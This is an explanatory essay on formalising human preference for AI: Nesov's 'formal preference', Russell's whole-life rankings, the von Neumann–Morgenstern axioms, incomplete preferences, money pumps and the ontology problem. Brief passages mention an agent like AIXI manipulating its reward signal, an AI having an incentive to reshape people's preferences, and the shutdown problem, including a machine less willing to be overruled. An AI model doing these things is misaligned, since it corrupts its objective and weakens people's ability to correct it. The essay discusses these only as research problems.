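# Human Preference as a Formal Object for AI to Optimise

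## What does it mean to treat human preference as a formal object?

In everyday speech, a preference is a liking for one thing over another. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for a particular person's comparison of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard form as "Agent A prefers X to Y". It describes a preference as concerning value rather than fact, belonging to somebody, and always being comparative, unlike "good" or "desired", which apply to one thing at a time. Such comparisons are easy to write in symbols and reason about mathematically.

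Some alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems do what humans want, have proposed taking this much further. They would combine a person's preferences about everything a powerful machine could affect into a single mathematical object, then build a machine that uses it to choose what to do. Nobody has produced such an object, and people disagree about whether a human being has the preferences needed to construct one.

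### The 2010 dispute

An early and fairly clear argument about the idea took place in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members wrote a great deal about the dangers of advanced AI. It began as a debate over whether to prioritise research on whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, or on a theory of "friendly AI", a machine designed from scratch to act reliably for human good. The opening post favoured emulation, on the grounds that the world already has many reasonably sane minds and only needs to speed some of them up. If a thousand engineers, philosophers and businesspeople became software and a few turned out to be sociopaths, the rest could restrain them.

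A commenter on the same side added that human values would shift whichever path people took. The commenter wrote that we really want the values we would hold after growing smarter and thinking for a long time, not our current ones. Emulation removes the need to guess those values, because we could make people smarter and then see what they value.

A commenter signing as andreas answered that this had things the wrong way round. People do want their current preferences to come true, since that is what the word means. They just don't know what those preferences are, partly because they are not clever enough and have not had time to work it out. If researchers found a way to refer to human preference as a formal object, and built machines that use this object to choose what to do, then preferences need not drift at all. (Andreas also doubted that anyone could trust an enhanced mind without such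 a theory.)

The defender of emulation was not persuaded. We may well prefer to be open to our preferences changing, and they do change in any case, which many people regard as a basic part of being human.

At this point Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, objected to the use of the word "preference". In that discussion, Nesov wrote, it referred to "that which isn't to be changed, ever". It had little to do with likes or wants, although it would have to describe what a person's likes and wants should be and how they should develop. Nesov defined it as the formal goal system that a person, after reflection and with more knowledge, would think it best to give to a very powerful AI. Elsewhere Nesov called this a person's *formal preference*. The opponent was talking about everyday preferences, meaning what somebody wants, likes or chooses at a given time, which can conflict and change.

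The two were partly using "preference" in different senses, and they noticed. Nesov withdrew the claim to authority over how the opponent used the word, and said the problem was that the opponent had read andreas's comment in the wrong sense. The opponent proposed calling Nesov's concept "exact preference" and the ordinary one "complex preference". The opponent also agreed that if a person's messy wants can be represented as an exact preference, then any drift away from it is bad.

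The labels did not end the disagreement. The opponent doubted that people have a core set of preferences that introspection could find, and suspected that looking for them would change them. People often explain a change in one preference by pointing to another, but these explanations might run in a circle and never reach a foundation. The opponent also made a more practical objection, that nobody in 2010 had an exact preference by which to judge research programmes, so people had to choose between them using the messy preferences they did have.

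That practical complaint seems right to me, as far as it goes, but Nesov and andreas had a fair reply. Anyone who claims that smarter emulated people will end up valuing the right things is claiming that the result will be good by some standard, and it is reasonable to ask which standard. A concept can be useful for defining success before anyone can measure it.

Nesov also answered the worry that a fixed standard would keep people from changing. A standard can stay the same while calling for growth, surprise and a certain kind of moral progress, and no one needs to know in advance everything it implies. Nesov compared it to a computer program. The source code stays the same while the program runs and determines everything the program will do, yet no general method can determine whether a given program will ever stop. Similarly, a person could have a completely definite formal preference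 and never know all of it. The argument does not establish that any human being has a formal preference, which was the opponent's main doubt.

### Nesov's test question

In another discussion, Nesov described formal preference as the answer to the question of what should be done with the world if you had to decide once and for all eternity. If you declined to answer, the world would be rewritten at random.

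Nesov added that the answer has to specify what to do at every level of power to determine events, from a small influence to complete control. A description of the best possible world is not enough, because nobody knows how much can actually be achieved. In Nesov's view, no person could write the answer out in full, and wherever it is vague, the outcome is left to chance and an opportunity to make the world better is wasted.

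This does not quite match the definition from the emulation debate, where formal preference was whatever would be best by a person's own standards after reflection, so a person could be mistaken about it. Here Nesov said that it is an answer the person gives, not something the person "has" or "cares about", and that their wishes define it only so far as they manage to express them. The person therefore partly decides what their formal preference is, whereas the earlier definition left it for a theorist to discover. The two definitions agree if the answer is the one a person would give after ideal reflection, which is probably what Nesov intended, but then formal preference depends heavily on what that reflection consists of and on whether it would always produce the same answer.

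One reply to Nesov argued that formal preferences defined this way would be much harder to extract from actual humans than utility functions in the economist's original sense, because they hardly influence what people do from day to day. This is a strong objection, since the further a definition of preference moves from ordinary choices, the less evidence those choices provide about it. An economist can learn how someone ranks apples and pears by watching them shop, but nobody has been observed deciding the fate of the world, and people's shopping habits reveal little about how they would decide it. The objection doesn't refute the concept, since something can be well defined and still hard to measure.

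### Four basic concepts

The literature uses four technical terms constantly, and it is easy to run them together. One small example is enough for all of them.

Ana travels to work each morning. She can walk for twenty-five minutes through a park or take the number 4 or number 7 bus. She likes the walk best in dry weather and hates it in the rain. She doesn't care which bus she takes.

A *preference relation* records, for any two options, whether a person ranks one higher, ranks them equally, or does not rank them against each other. Ana ranks a dry walk above either bus, the two buses equally, and a wet walk last. Logicians write A ≻ B for "A is better than B" (strict preference) and A ∼ B for "A and B are equal in value" (indifference). They often define these two relations from a third, A ≽ B, which means "A is at least as good as B". A ≻ B holds when A ≽ B is true and B ≽ A is false,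 and A ∼ B holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A are both true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some properties are part of the meaning of these terms. For instance, if Ana strictly prefers the dry walk to a bus, she cannot also strictly prefer that bus to the dry walk.

The set of things that the relation ranks is its *domain*. Ana's has four members.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each option. *How Not to be Stupid*, an introductory post on decision theory, states the rule that options of equal rank get equal numbers and higher-ranked options get higher numbers. Many sets of numbers follow this rule, because applying any strictly increasing function to one such set produces another. Here are three that fit Ana's ranking.

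| Trip | First numbering | Second numbering | Third numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, dry | 3 | 100 | 5 |
| Number 4 bus | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Number 7 bus | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Walk, rain | 1 | −4 | −5 |

Only the order of the numbers counts, so the second column does not mean that Ana enjoys a dry walk fourteen times as much as a bus ride. But suppose the chance of rain is one half and Ana must choose before she knows whether it will rain. The average value of walking is 2 on the first numbering, the same as the bus, and 48 on the second, far above the bus's 7. Two utility functions that rank every certain outcome the same way can therefore rank a gamble differently. To choose between them, we need to know how Ana ranks gambles as well as trips. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to build utility functions from this richer ranking. In these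 functions, the differences between numbers carry information, though the zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. On that view, Ana prefers the walk because it gives her more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank their options. After that, preference became the basic notion and utility a way of representing it with numbers. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no mention of mental states, but most economists did not go that far. This history matters to the AI project because a utility function, in the modern sense, is no more definite than the ranking it represents, so if Ana has no settled ranking,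 assigning numbers to her options will not give her one.

A *policy*, which some writers call a strategy, is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Ana's policy might be to walk if the sky is clear at eight o'clock and otherwise to take the first bus that comes. A policy describes an agent's behaviour, which can differ from its preferences. If Ana oversleeps twice a week and takes the bus on fine mornings, those bus rides are part of her policy even though she would rather have walked.

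A *reward function* scores each step of behaviour, whereas a utility function can score a whole outcome at once. Suppose Ana gets one point for every five minutes of walking in dry air, loses one for every five minutes of walking in rain, and gets nothing for time on a bus. A dry walk then adds up to 5, a wet one to −5 and a bus ride to 0, which is the third numbering in the table. AI engineers like this form because a machine can learn from it as it goes along. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes the usual arrangement, in which designers give a reinforcement learning system a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The discount factor is a number that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, Ana's dry walk would be worth 1 + 0.9 +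 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1.

An engineer normally starts with a reward function and derives a policy from it. Recovering a person's preferences means working in the other direction, from what the person does to a reward function that explains it. This requires deciding how to interpret actions that may not reflect what the person wants, such as oversleeping.

### Russell's definition

The best-known version of the idea is in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, reprints a passage in which Russell explains why he talks about preferences and not values. He meant "value" in the technical sense, roughly a synonym for utility, which measures how desirable anything is "from pizza to paradise". In ordinary usage, though, values are what people use to resolve moral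 dilemmas, and critics kept asking whose values he meant to put into the machine. Russell wanted machines to learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer", while treating these predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He did not want to install any value system.

In Russell's account, people rank whole lives. He imagines showing a person films of two possible future lives, from start to finish, and finding out which one they would pick. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of his book, explains why the films cover whole lives. A machine trying to give somebody what they want could aim at what they want now, what they say they want their life to look like in ten years, or what they will want when they die. A complete life includes all of these stages, so a person who ranks complete lives has already weighed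 the stages against one another.

One objection in the same summary is that the possible lives are too many and too detailed for any person to take in, and probably for any computer to compare atom by atom. Somebody would have to simplify them, and there is no obvious place to start. My own objection is that the film does not entirely remove the question about time. The viewer still judges at a particular age and in a particular mood, and watching two whole lifetimes would change the viewer somewhat. So Russell's test, like Nesov's question, relies on an imaginary judge with powers that no real person has.

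A model of a person could do the judging. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, which compares Russell's book with an AI design from 2012, points out that Russell has people watch films, while the earlier design connected models of present-day humans to interactive visualisations. Using models would remove the limits on patience and time, but would rely on the model reacting as the person would.

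Russell and Nesov both take preference to be something more comprehensive than momentary wants, and both accept that no one can write it down. Nesov emphasises that the standard must be exact and never change, while Russell emphasises that the machine should be uncertain about preferences and keep learning about them from human behaviour. A machine of Russell's kind can be useful with a rough and partial picture of what Ana prefers, but there must still be facts about her preferences for the picture to capture more or less accurately.

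### What a theory of preference would have to supply

Extending the table from Ana's journey to work to her whole life, and to everything a powerful machine might do to it, would require a structure, a domain, an extraction method, a treatment of error and a rule for change over time.

The structure is the mathematical form of the object. In the example of Ana's commute, it is a ranking with no gaps, which numbers can represent neatly. A whole person's preferences may not be so orderly, and it is tempting to tidy them up. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on turning one person's conflicting preferences into a utility function, warned in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that it is very easy to make preferences consistent by making them simple or flat. He thought the risk of losing valuable preferences this way was much greater than any gain in elegance, so he accepted a messier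 synthesis to keep as many of them as possible.

Treating preference as a formal object also requires deciding what it ranks. Ana's four trips simplified the options, since how she feels about a wet walk surely depends on whether she has a meeting at nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about economists, who usually describe options as bundles of goods. Whether somebody prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to light a fire or build a shelter. The natural remedy is to describe each option more fully, until the options are entire lives, as for Russell, or entire strategies, as for Nesov.

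An *extraction method* is a rule that takes data about a person, from behaviour or from the brain, and returns a formal preference. Andreas saw that identifying a correct method might be circular. A correct method returns the person's actual preferences, but those preferences may themselves help to settle which method is correct, and nobody can consult them precisely until a method has extracted them. Andreas later became less sure that the problem was real, because knowing what kind of object a preference is would already narrow down what a correct method must be like. That is a reason to work on structure and domain first. I doubt that it removes the circularity completely, since two methods could return objects of the right kind and still return different preferences for Ana.

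They could disagree, for example, about the mornings when she overslept. One method counts the bus rides as mistakes, and another infers that Ana values sleep more than walking. Both fit everything she did. Choosing between them requires a *normative assumption* about what counts as a person's error or true aim, which observation alone cannot supply. Slides by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list more serious complications in real people: they have limited powers of computation, they are irrational, their emotional states affect what they do, and their preferences are inconsistent and coloured by memory. The slides also mention psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "two selves". A theory has to specify which of these are noise around a preference and which are part of it. Emotion is probably both, since it can distort a choice or reveal what somebody cares about.

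Finally, preferences change, and Russell's slides call them "plastic". *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a commentary on the book, relays Russell's puzzle of whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to start preferring B to A. Judged by their current preferences, they would be arranging to get less of what they want. Yet people often look back on such changes with approval. Nesov acknowledged both points, remarking that a past self would prefer its preference not to change even though the present self is glad to have the one it has. Russell distinguishes two problems. The philosophical one is how to decide on behalf of a person whose preferences change, and the practical one is how to ensure that an AI system has no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A formal preference in Nesov's sense would itself have to specify which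 changes are welcome.

People who build preference software tend to work from a shorter list than this one. *Preference*, a 2012 LessWrong wiki entry by pedrochaves, Grognor and Vladimir_Nesov, describes four steps: acquire preferences from a user, for instance by asking questions; build a mathematical model of them; find a symbolic language to represent them; and reason with the result. These steps cover extraction and structure, but not how to decide when the user's answers are mistaken or what to do when the answers are different next year. A machine that is supposed to act on somebody's preferences forever needs to handle both problems, though a program that recommends films does not.

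### One person or many

All of this concerns a single person. Combining many people's preferences is a further problem, which Russell's slides for the Future of Life Institute treat separately under the heading "One robot, many humans". The main mathematical result there, due to the economist John Harsanyi, is that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about the future, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the individual utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. According to a 2018 result by Andrew Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai, when people's beliefs differ, the weights shift over time towards those whose predictions turn out to be correct.

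Ana may care about her neighbours, and her formal preference will then reflect that. But her formal preference does not determine how much her preferences should count against theirs when they conflict. One answer is to add up everyone's utilities with equal weight. The philosopher Robert Nozick's objection is the "utility monster", a being who gains so much from every resource that the sum is largest when the monster has everything. Another question is whether every preference should count. In his slides, Russell suggests giving zero weight to preferences that aim at other people's harm, such as sadism, and extends this to pride and envy. In the exchange with Gardels, he said that trade-offs between people are unavoidable whoever makes the choice, whether "an AI system, the UN, the Berggruen Institute, Microsoft, or God".

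## Must a person's preferences form a complete and consistent ranking?

Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums assumes that each person has a utility function. A person has one that covers both gambles and guaranteed outcomes only if their preferences are orderly enough to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The axioms apply to preferences between gambles. The expression pX + (1−p)Z stands for a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a gamble that gives it with probability 1.

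| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the person ranks one higher or ranks them equally | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over along a chain | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | A high enough chance of something better is worth some risk of something worse, and a low enough chance is not | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |
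| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change which is better | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1 |

The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the theorem in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose average, weighted by probability, is higher for whichever gamble the person prefers. The theorem does not establish whether any real person satisfies the axioms.

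The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. We can assign a utility of 1 to Ana's best trip to work, the dry walk, and 0 to her worst, the wet walk. We then offer her a choice between a guaranteed bus ride and a walk with a probability p of dry weather. Continuity implies that she takes the walk when p is high enough and the bus when p is low enough. Independence implies that she always prefers a higher chance of the dry walk, so her choice switches only once as p rises. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, the walk's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The bus also has a utility of 0.7, because equally ranked options have equal utilities.

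That answer rules out all three numberings that fitted Ana's ranking earlier, because on a scale from 0 to 1 they put the bus at 0.5, 0.11 and 0.5, not 0.7. It also implies that she should take the bus if the chance of rain is one half, because walking is then worth only 0.5. A coin toss between a dry walk and a bus ride is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so she should be indifferent between the toss and a walk with an 85% chance of dry weather. Any gamble over her trips can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best one, which is most of the proof.

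The method needs completeness at the switching point. Ana might prefer the bus when the chance of dry weather is below 0.6, prefer the walk when it is above 0.8, and have no ranking in between. The method then gives a range instead of a single number.

### Options that a person cannot rank

The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes this remark as a reason for doing without that axiom. To see why, suppose Ana has two job offers and scores each for pay and fulfilment. Job A scores 10 for pay and 2 for fulfilment, while job B scores 3 for pay and 9 for fulfilment. She has no rate at which she would trade pay for fulfilment, so she prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. She therefore prefers neither job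 to the other.

A standard test distinguishes this from indifference. Let A+ be job A with slightly better pay and slightly more fulfilling work, at (11, 3). Ana prefers A+ to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, this small improvement should make her prefer A+ to B. It doesn't, because A+ still scores only 3 on fulfilment and B scores 9. Thornley calls a lack of preference that survives such an improvement a *preferential gap*. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might stay torn if the egg came with a dollar, whereas adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would settle the choice between them.

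The test can wrongly indicate that preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a person may be indifferent between neighbouring cups and still prefer the first to the last. That person's indifference also survives small improvements, but because it is not transitive, rather than because the preferences are incomplete. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. Ana's preferences between the jobs are clearly incomplete, because the scores show where the gap comes from.

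Giving up completeness does not mean giving up numbers. In 1962 Aumann showed that, given suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that assigns a higher number to whichever option the person strictly prefers. Unfortunately it also assigns numbers to options the person cannot rank, so nobody can tell from the numbers where the gaps are. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dealt with this in 2004 by using a whole set of utility functions, U:

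X ≽ Y if and only if, for every u in U, the expected utility of X is at least as high as that of Y.

The ranking has a gap between X and Y when some of the functions favour X and others favour Y. For Ana, U contains the function w × pay + (1−w) × fulfilment for every weight w from 0 to 1. Job A then gets 2 + 8w, job B gets 9 − 6w and A+ gets 3 + 8w. A+ beats A by one point at every weight. A beats B only when w is above 0.5, and A+ beats B only when w is above about 0.43, so the improvement lowers the weight needed to beat B but leaves a gap. If Ana decided that pay deserved a weight between 0.6 and 0.8, she would still have a set of functions, but they would all put A above B. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) obtains a similar result for people whose probabilities and utilities are both unsettled.

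These sets relax completeness but keep transitivity. That may not be enough to describe real people's preferences, since *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity occur together in experimental data.

Gambles raise a further problem for incomplete preferences. If job C scores (6, 5), every function in Ana's set ranks a coin toss between A and B above C, because the toss averages (6.5, 5.5). Yet she would choose the toss knowing that she prefers neither A nor B to C. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that a person can prefer one lottery to another only if they prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proved that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough domain, this principle conflicts with independence, and built a theory that gives up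 independence. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, used a weak version of the principle to argue that there is no incomparability of value.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance. In their example, someone prefers a salary of $160,000 with 35 days' holiday to a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The sure offer is better than the toss on average pay and average holiday, so the preference makes sense even if the person couldn't rank the sure offer against either package alone. Similarly, Ana's toss gives her more, on average, of both things she cares about, and it is hard to see why she should also need to prefer one of the jobs outright.

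### Money pumps

The usual argument for orderly preferences is that you can lose money without them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A because the difference in pay is large. Starting with A, they pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. They end up with their original contract and $60 less.

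An academic who knew the dean's plan would stop after the first swap and keep C, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The dean now announces that the academic can first make a small payment to keep A and receive no further offers. If they refuse, the dean will offer B, and if they refuse B, the dean will offer C. If they refuse all three offers, they keep A for free. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, and they prefer B. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B, and they would rather make the small payment and keep A. So even though they know every offer in advance, they pay to keep A when they could have kept it for free by refusing three times.

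Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose Ana holds A+. Someone offers her B for it, and since she does not prefer A+ to B, she might accept. They then offer her A for B, which she might also accept. She has gone from (11, 3) to (10, 2), a loss on both scores. But her preferences did not require either swap, so she could have kept A+ or stopped at B.

Gustafsson's version is meant to force her. She starts with A+ and hears the following offers in order. The offers stop once she accepts one.

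| Offer | What Ana gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A slightly worse A+, (10.5, 2.5) |
| 2 | Job A, (10, 2) |
| 3 | Job B, (3, 9) |
| 4 | A slightly worse B, (2, 8) |
| None | A+, (11, 3) |

At offer 4 she cannot rank her two options, so she might pick either. Refusing B at offer 3 could therefore leave her with a worse version of B and cannot get her anything she prefers to B, so a cautious person takes B. This means that at offer 2 she faces a choice between A and B, and again might pick either. Refusing offer 1 could leave her with A, which is worse than what she is offered, and cannot get her anything she prefers to that offer. So she accepts and pays for what she could have kept.

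The obvious reply is that Ana could refuse all four offers. Gustafsson rules this out with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. On this principle, having refused offer 1 gives Ana no reason to avoid job A at offer 2. Thornley thinks agents with gaps have good reason to consider the options they have turned down. They can adopt a policy of never choosing anything they like less than one of those options. Under that policy, Ana would not accept A at offer 2 or the worse B at offer 4. Refusing offer 1 could then lead only to A+ or B, so caution no longer gives her a reason to pay. The policy also never makes her act against a preference, because it applies only where she has a gap.

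Thornley's argument is stronger. It seems sensible for someone to remember what they gave up, and Gustafsson's principle is much less obvious than the claim that paying for nothing is bad. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

### Do advanced agents need a utility function?

Many people who worry about AI have claimed that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, sums up the claim in its title. Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and objects that no theorem establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern exploitation, and the complete class theorem,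 which does concern bad strategies, assumes completeness and transitivity. That leaves money-pump arguments, but Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so these arguments depend on the disputed pump above.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns Thornley's policy into a formal rule and proves that agents who follow it avoid dominated plans, even when they are uncertain what will happen. A plan is dominated if the agent strictly prefers another available plan. The proof assumes that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

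One worry about such rules is that they in effect complete the agent's preferences. Once Ana has turned down A+ for B, she will never take A, and from then on she acts just like someone who prefers B to A. Petersen compares her to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay, since either plan was acceptable at the start. A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the preferences still get completed, only all at the first moment. Petersen is right about what the mule prefers, but the objection has some force for a machine that acts permanently on somebody's behalf, because an arbitrary choice of plan at the outset could shape the person's life as firmly as a real preference would.

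*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) challenges the claim on different grounds. Bales suspects that the money pump against incompleteness does work as a prediction about advanced AI, but points out that nobody has a true money pump against preferences that violate continuity. Someone who refuses any gamble with a risk of C, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C and also a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk. This is odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, deliberately drop continuity so that a machine ranks an instruction to shut down above any amount of success at a task.

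Bales also doubts that the benefits of full protection from money pumps outweigh the drawbacks. Satisfying the axioms over a finely described world takes an unmanageable amount of computation, and most real exploitation works through fraud, threats or superior knowledge, which a perfect utility function does not protect against. Company boards still function even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can break the cycle only by giving up one of those preferences, which is a loss by its current standards. A machine that corrected a person's preferences in this way would have to decide which one the person should give up.

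Philosophers dispute the other axioms too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites Larry Temkin, who challenges transitivity, and Lara Buchak, who challenges independence. AI researchers still commonly assume that good preferences are complete. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies the values of language models, calls complete and transitive preferences "coherent" because they "lack internal contradiction". But Ana's preferences between her job offers are incomplete without being contradictory. The argument against cyclic preferences is strong, at least for an agent whose trading partners know its preferences, but there is only a weak argument against incomplete ones.

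### Choosing with an incomplete ranking

A machine that knows only Ana's incomplete ranking can still narrow her choices. Given A, A+ and B, it can discard A because every utility function in her set ranks A+ higher, but it cannot rank the other two against each other.

Sometimes a gap makes no difference. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how language models reason with missing preferences, has four people choosing one of four flats. The aim is to make the worst rank that anyone gives the chosen flat as good as possible. The residents rank the flats as follows, best first:

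| Resident | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flat 4, flat 3, flat 1, flat 2 |
| 2 | Flat 4, flat 2, flat 1, flat 3 |
| 3 | Flat 1, flat 3, flat 2, flat 4 |
| 4 | Flat 2, flat 4, flat 1, flat 3 |

Flat 1 wins because no resident ranks it lower than third, while each of the other flats is some resident's last choice. If the machine has no data on whether resident 1 prefers flat 1 or flat 3, it can still choose flat 1, which wins either way. But if it has no data on how resident 1 orders flats 1 and 2, it has to get that data before choosing, because flat 2 would win if resident 1 ranked flat 1 last.

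Asking helps only if there is an answer to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those the person could close in exactly one way by learning or thinking more, those they could close in several ways, and those they could not close at all. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If Ana's gap between A+ and B could close in several ways, the machine's questions may determine which way it closes. If the gap could not close at all, the machine has to leave the choice to her or pick arbitrarily. Either way, it needs to record what she has turned down, because otherwise a series of individually harmless picks could take her from A+ to A.

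An AI that learns from a person's choices has to avoid mistaking arbitrary picks for preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers without letting them say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the machine, since they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. In their model, the machine has less reason to let a person overrule it when it has no uncertainty about what the person wants and models the person as irrational.

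## What would the ranking be a ranking of?

Each of Ana's job offers was a pair of scores, so it was clear what she was comparing. A machine that could affect her whole life would need a far larger domain, and someone would have to decide what kind of thing belongs in it. Theorists have suggested experiences, states of the world, whole histories, the histories of computer programs, and an agent's own possible policies. The choice matters because Ana's ranking cannot include a preference about anything the domain leaves out.

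### Five possible domains

A great advantage of ranking experiences is that the set of inputs an agent could receive stays the same even when its theories about the world change, as de Blanc points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, trying to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because people who build a machine care about what it does to the world, and the reward signal is only a stand-in that the machine might learn to manipulate.

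People also care about more than their own experiences. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. You can want that person to have had a happy life and never find out whether they did. Forged letters from them would give you the same experiences as real ones, but would not give you what you wanted. Even people who think only experiences matter normally mean everyone's experiences, not just their own.

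A ranking of states of the world can include the missing person. But a state describes the world at a single moment, so it leaves out how things came to be as they are. Suppose Ana wins a job fairly in one world and through a forged reference in another, and every trace of the forgery later disappears. The two worlds are now in the same state, though she may well prefer the first. Ranking whole histories solves this, but a history has to be described in terms of something, such as particles or fields. Nesov thought that histories of the universe were problematic in principle, because nobody will ever know the universe's laws for certain.

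Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, tried to get round that uncertainty by treating the universe as a computer program that contains the agent's decision procedure as one of its parts. Nobody knows which program it is, so the agent gets a list of them, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function U over combined records ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, where E1 is everything that happens when P1 runs. For each output Y that it could give, the agent estimates the probability of each combined record. It then gives the output with the highest expected utility:

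Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

Sometimes U is a weighted sum of separate scores for each program. It can also express preferences that no such sum captures, for instance that at least one program should contain music, so that music in a second program adds nothing to U.

One of Dai's examples shows how the domain matters. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with $100 and cares only about the history it finds itself in will refuse to pay once it sees heads. Dai's agent still counts the history in which the coin lands tails. If the predictor is always right, a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. A policy of paying leaves it with $0 on heads or $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, so it pays.

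Dai suggested extending the ranking to all mathematical structures, so that whatever physicists discover, the universe would correspond to some structure the agent had already ranked. Nesov objected that nobody can say what "all mathematical structures" includes, since any foundation for mathematics covers only part of what people could invent. Another commenter, Roko, complained that if every structure exists, an agent can choose only by giving some of them more weight than others, and it has to make up the weights. Dai answered that the weights could represent how much the agent cares about each part of reality. This is consistent, but Ana's formal preference would then have to include the weights, which makes it even harder to specify.

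Nesov proposed ranking the agent's possible policies, to address a difficulty that affects both states and histories.

### The ontology problem

An agent's *ontology* is its picture of what exists and what states those things can be in. The *ontology problem* is that a preference stated in one ontology may lose its meaning when a better one replaces it. De Blanc calls the moment of replacement an ontological crisis. In his example, designers teach a machine classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, or do not appear at all, its utility function has nothing to apply to.

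Something similar can happen to people. Much of what they want for themselves depends on the idea of a single future self. Nesov considered a teleporter that builds a copy of a traveller somewhere else and destroys the original after a delay. The traveller may agree to this beforehand, but the original starts to complain while waiting to be destroyed. In Nesov's view, these intuitions conflict because "me in the future" no longer refers to one thing.

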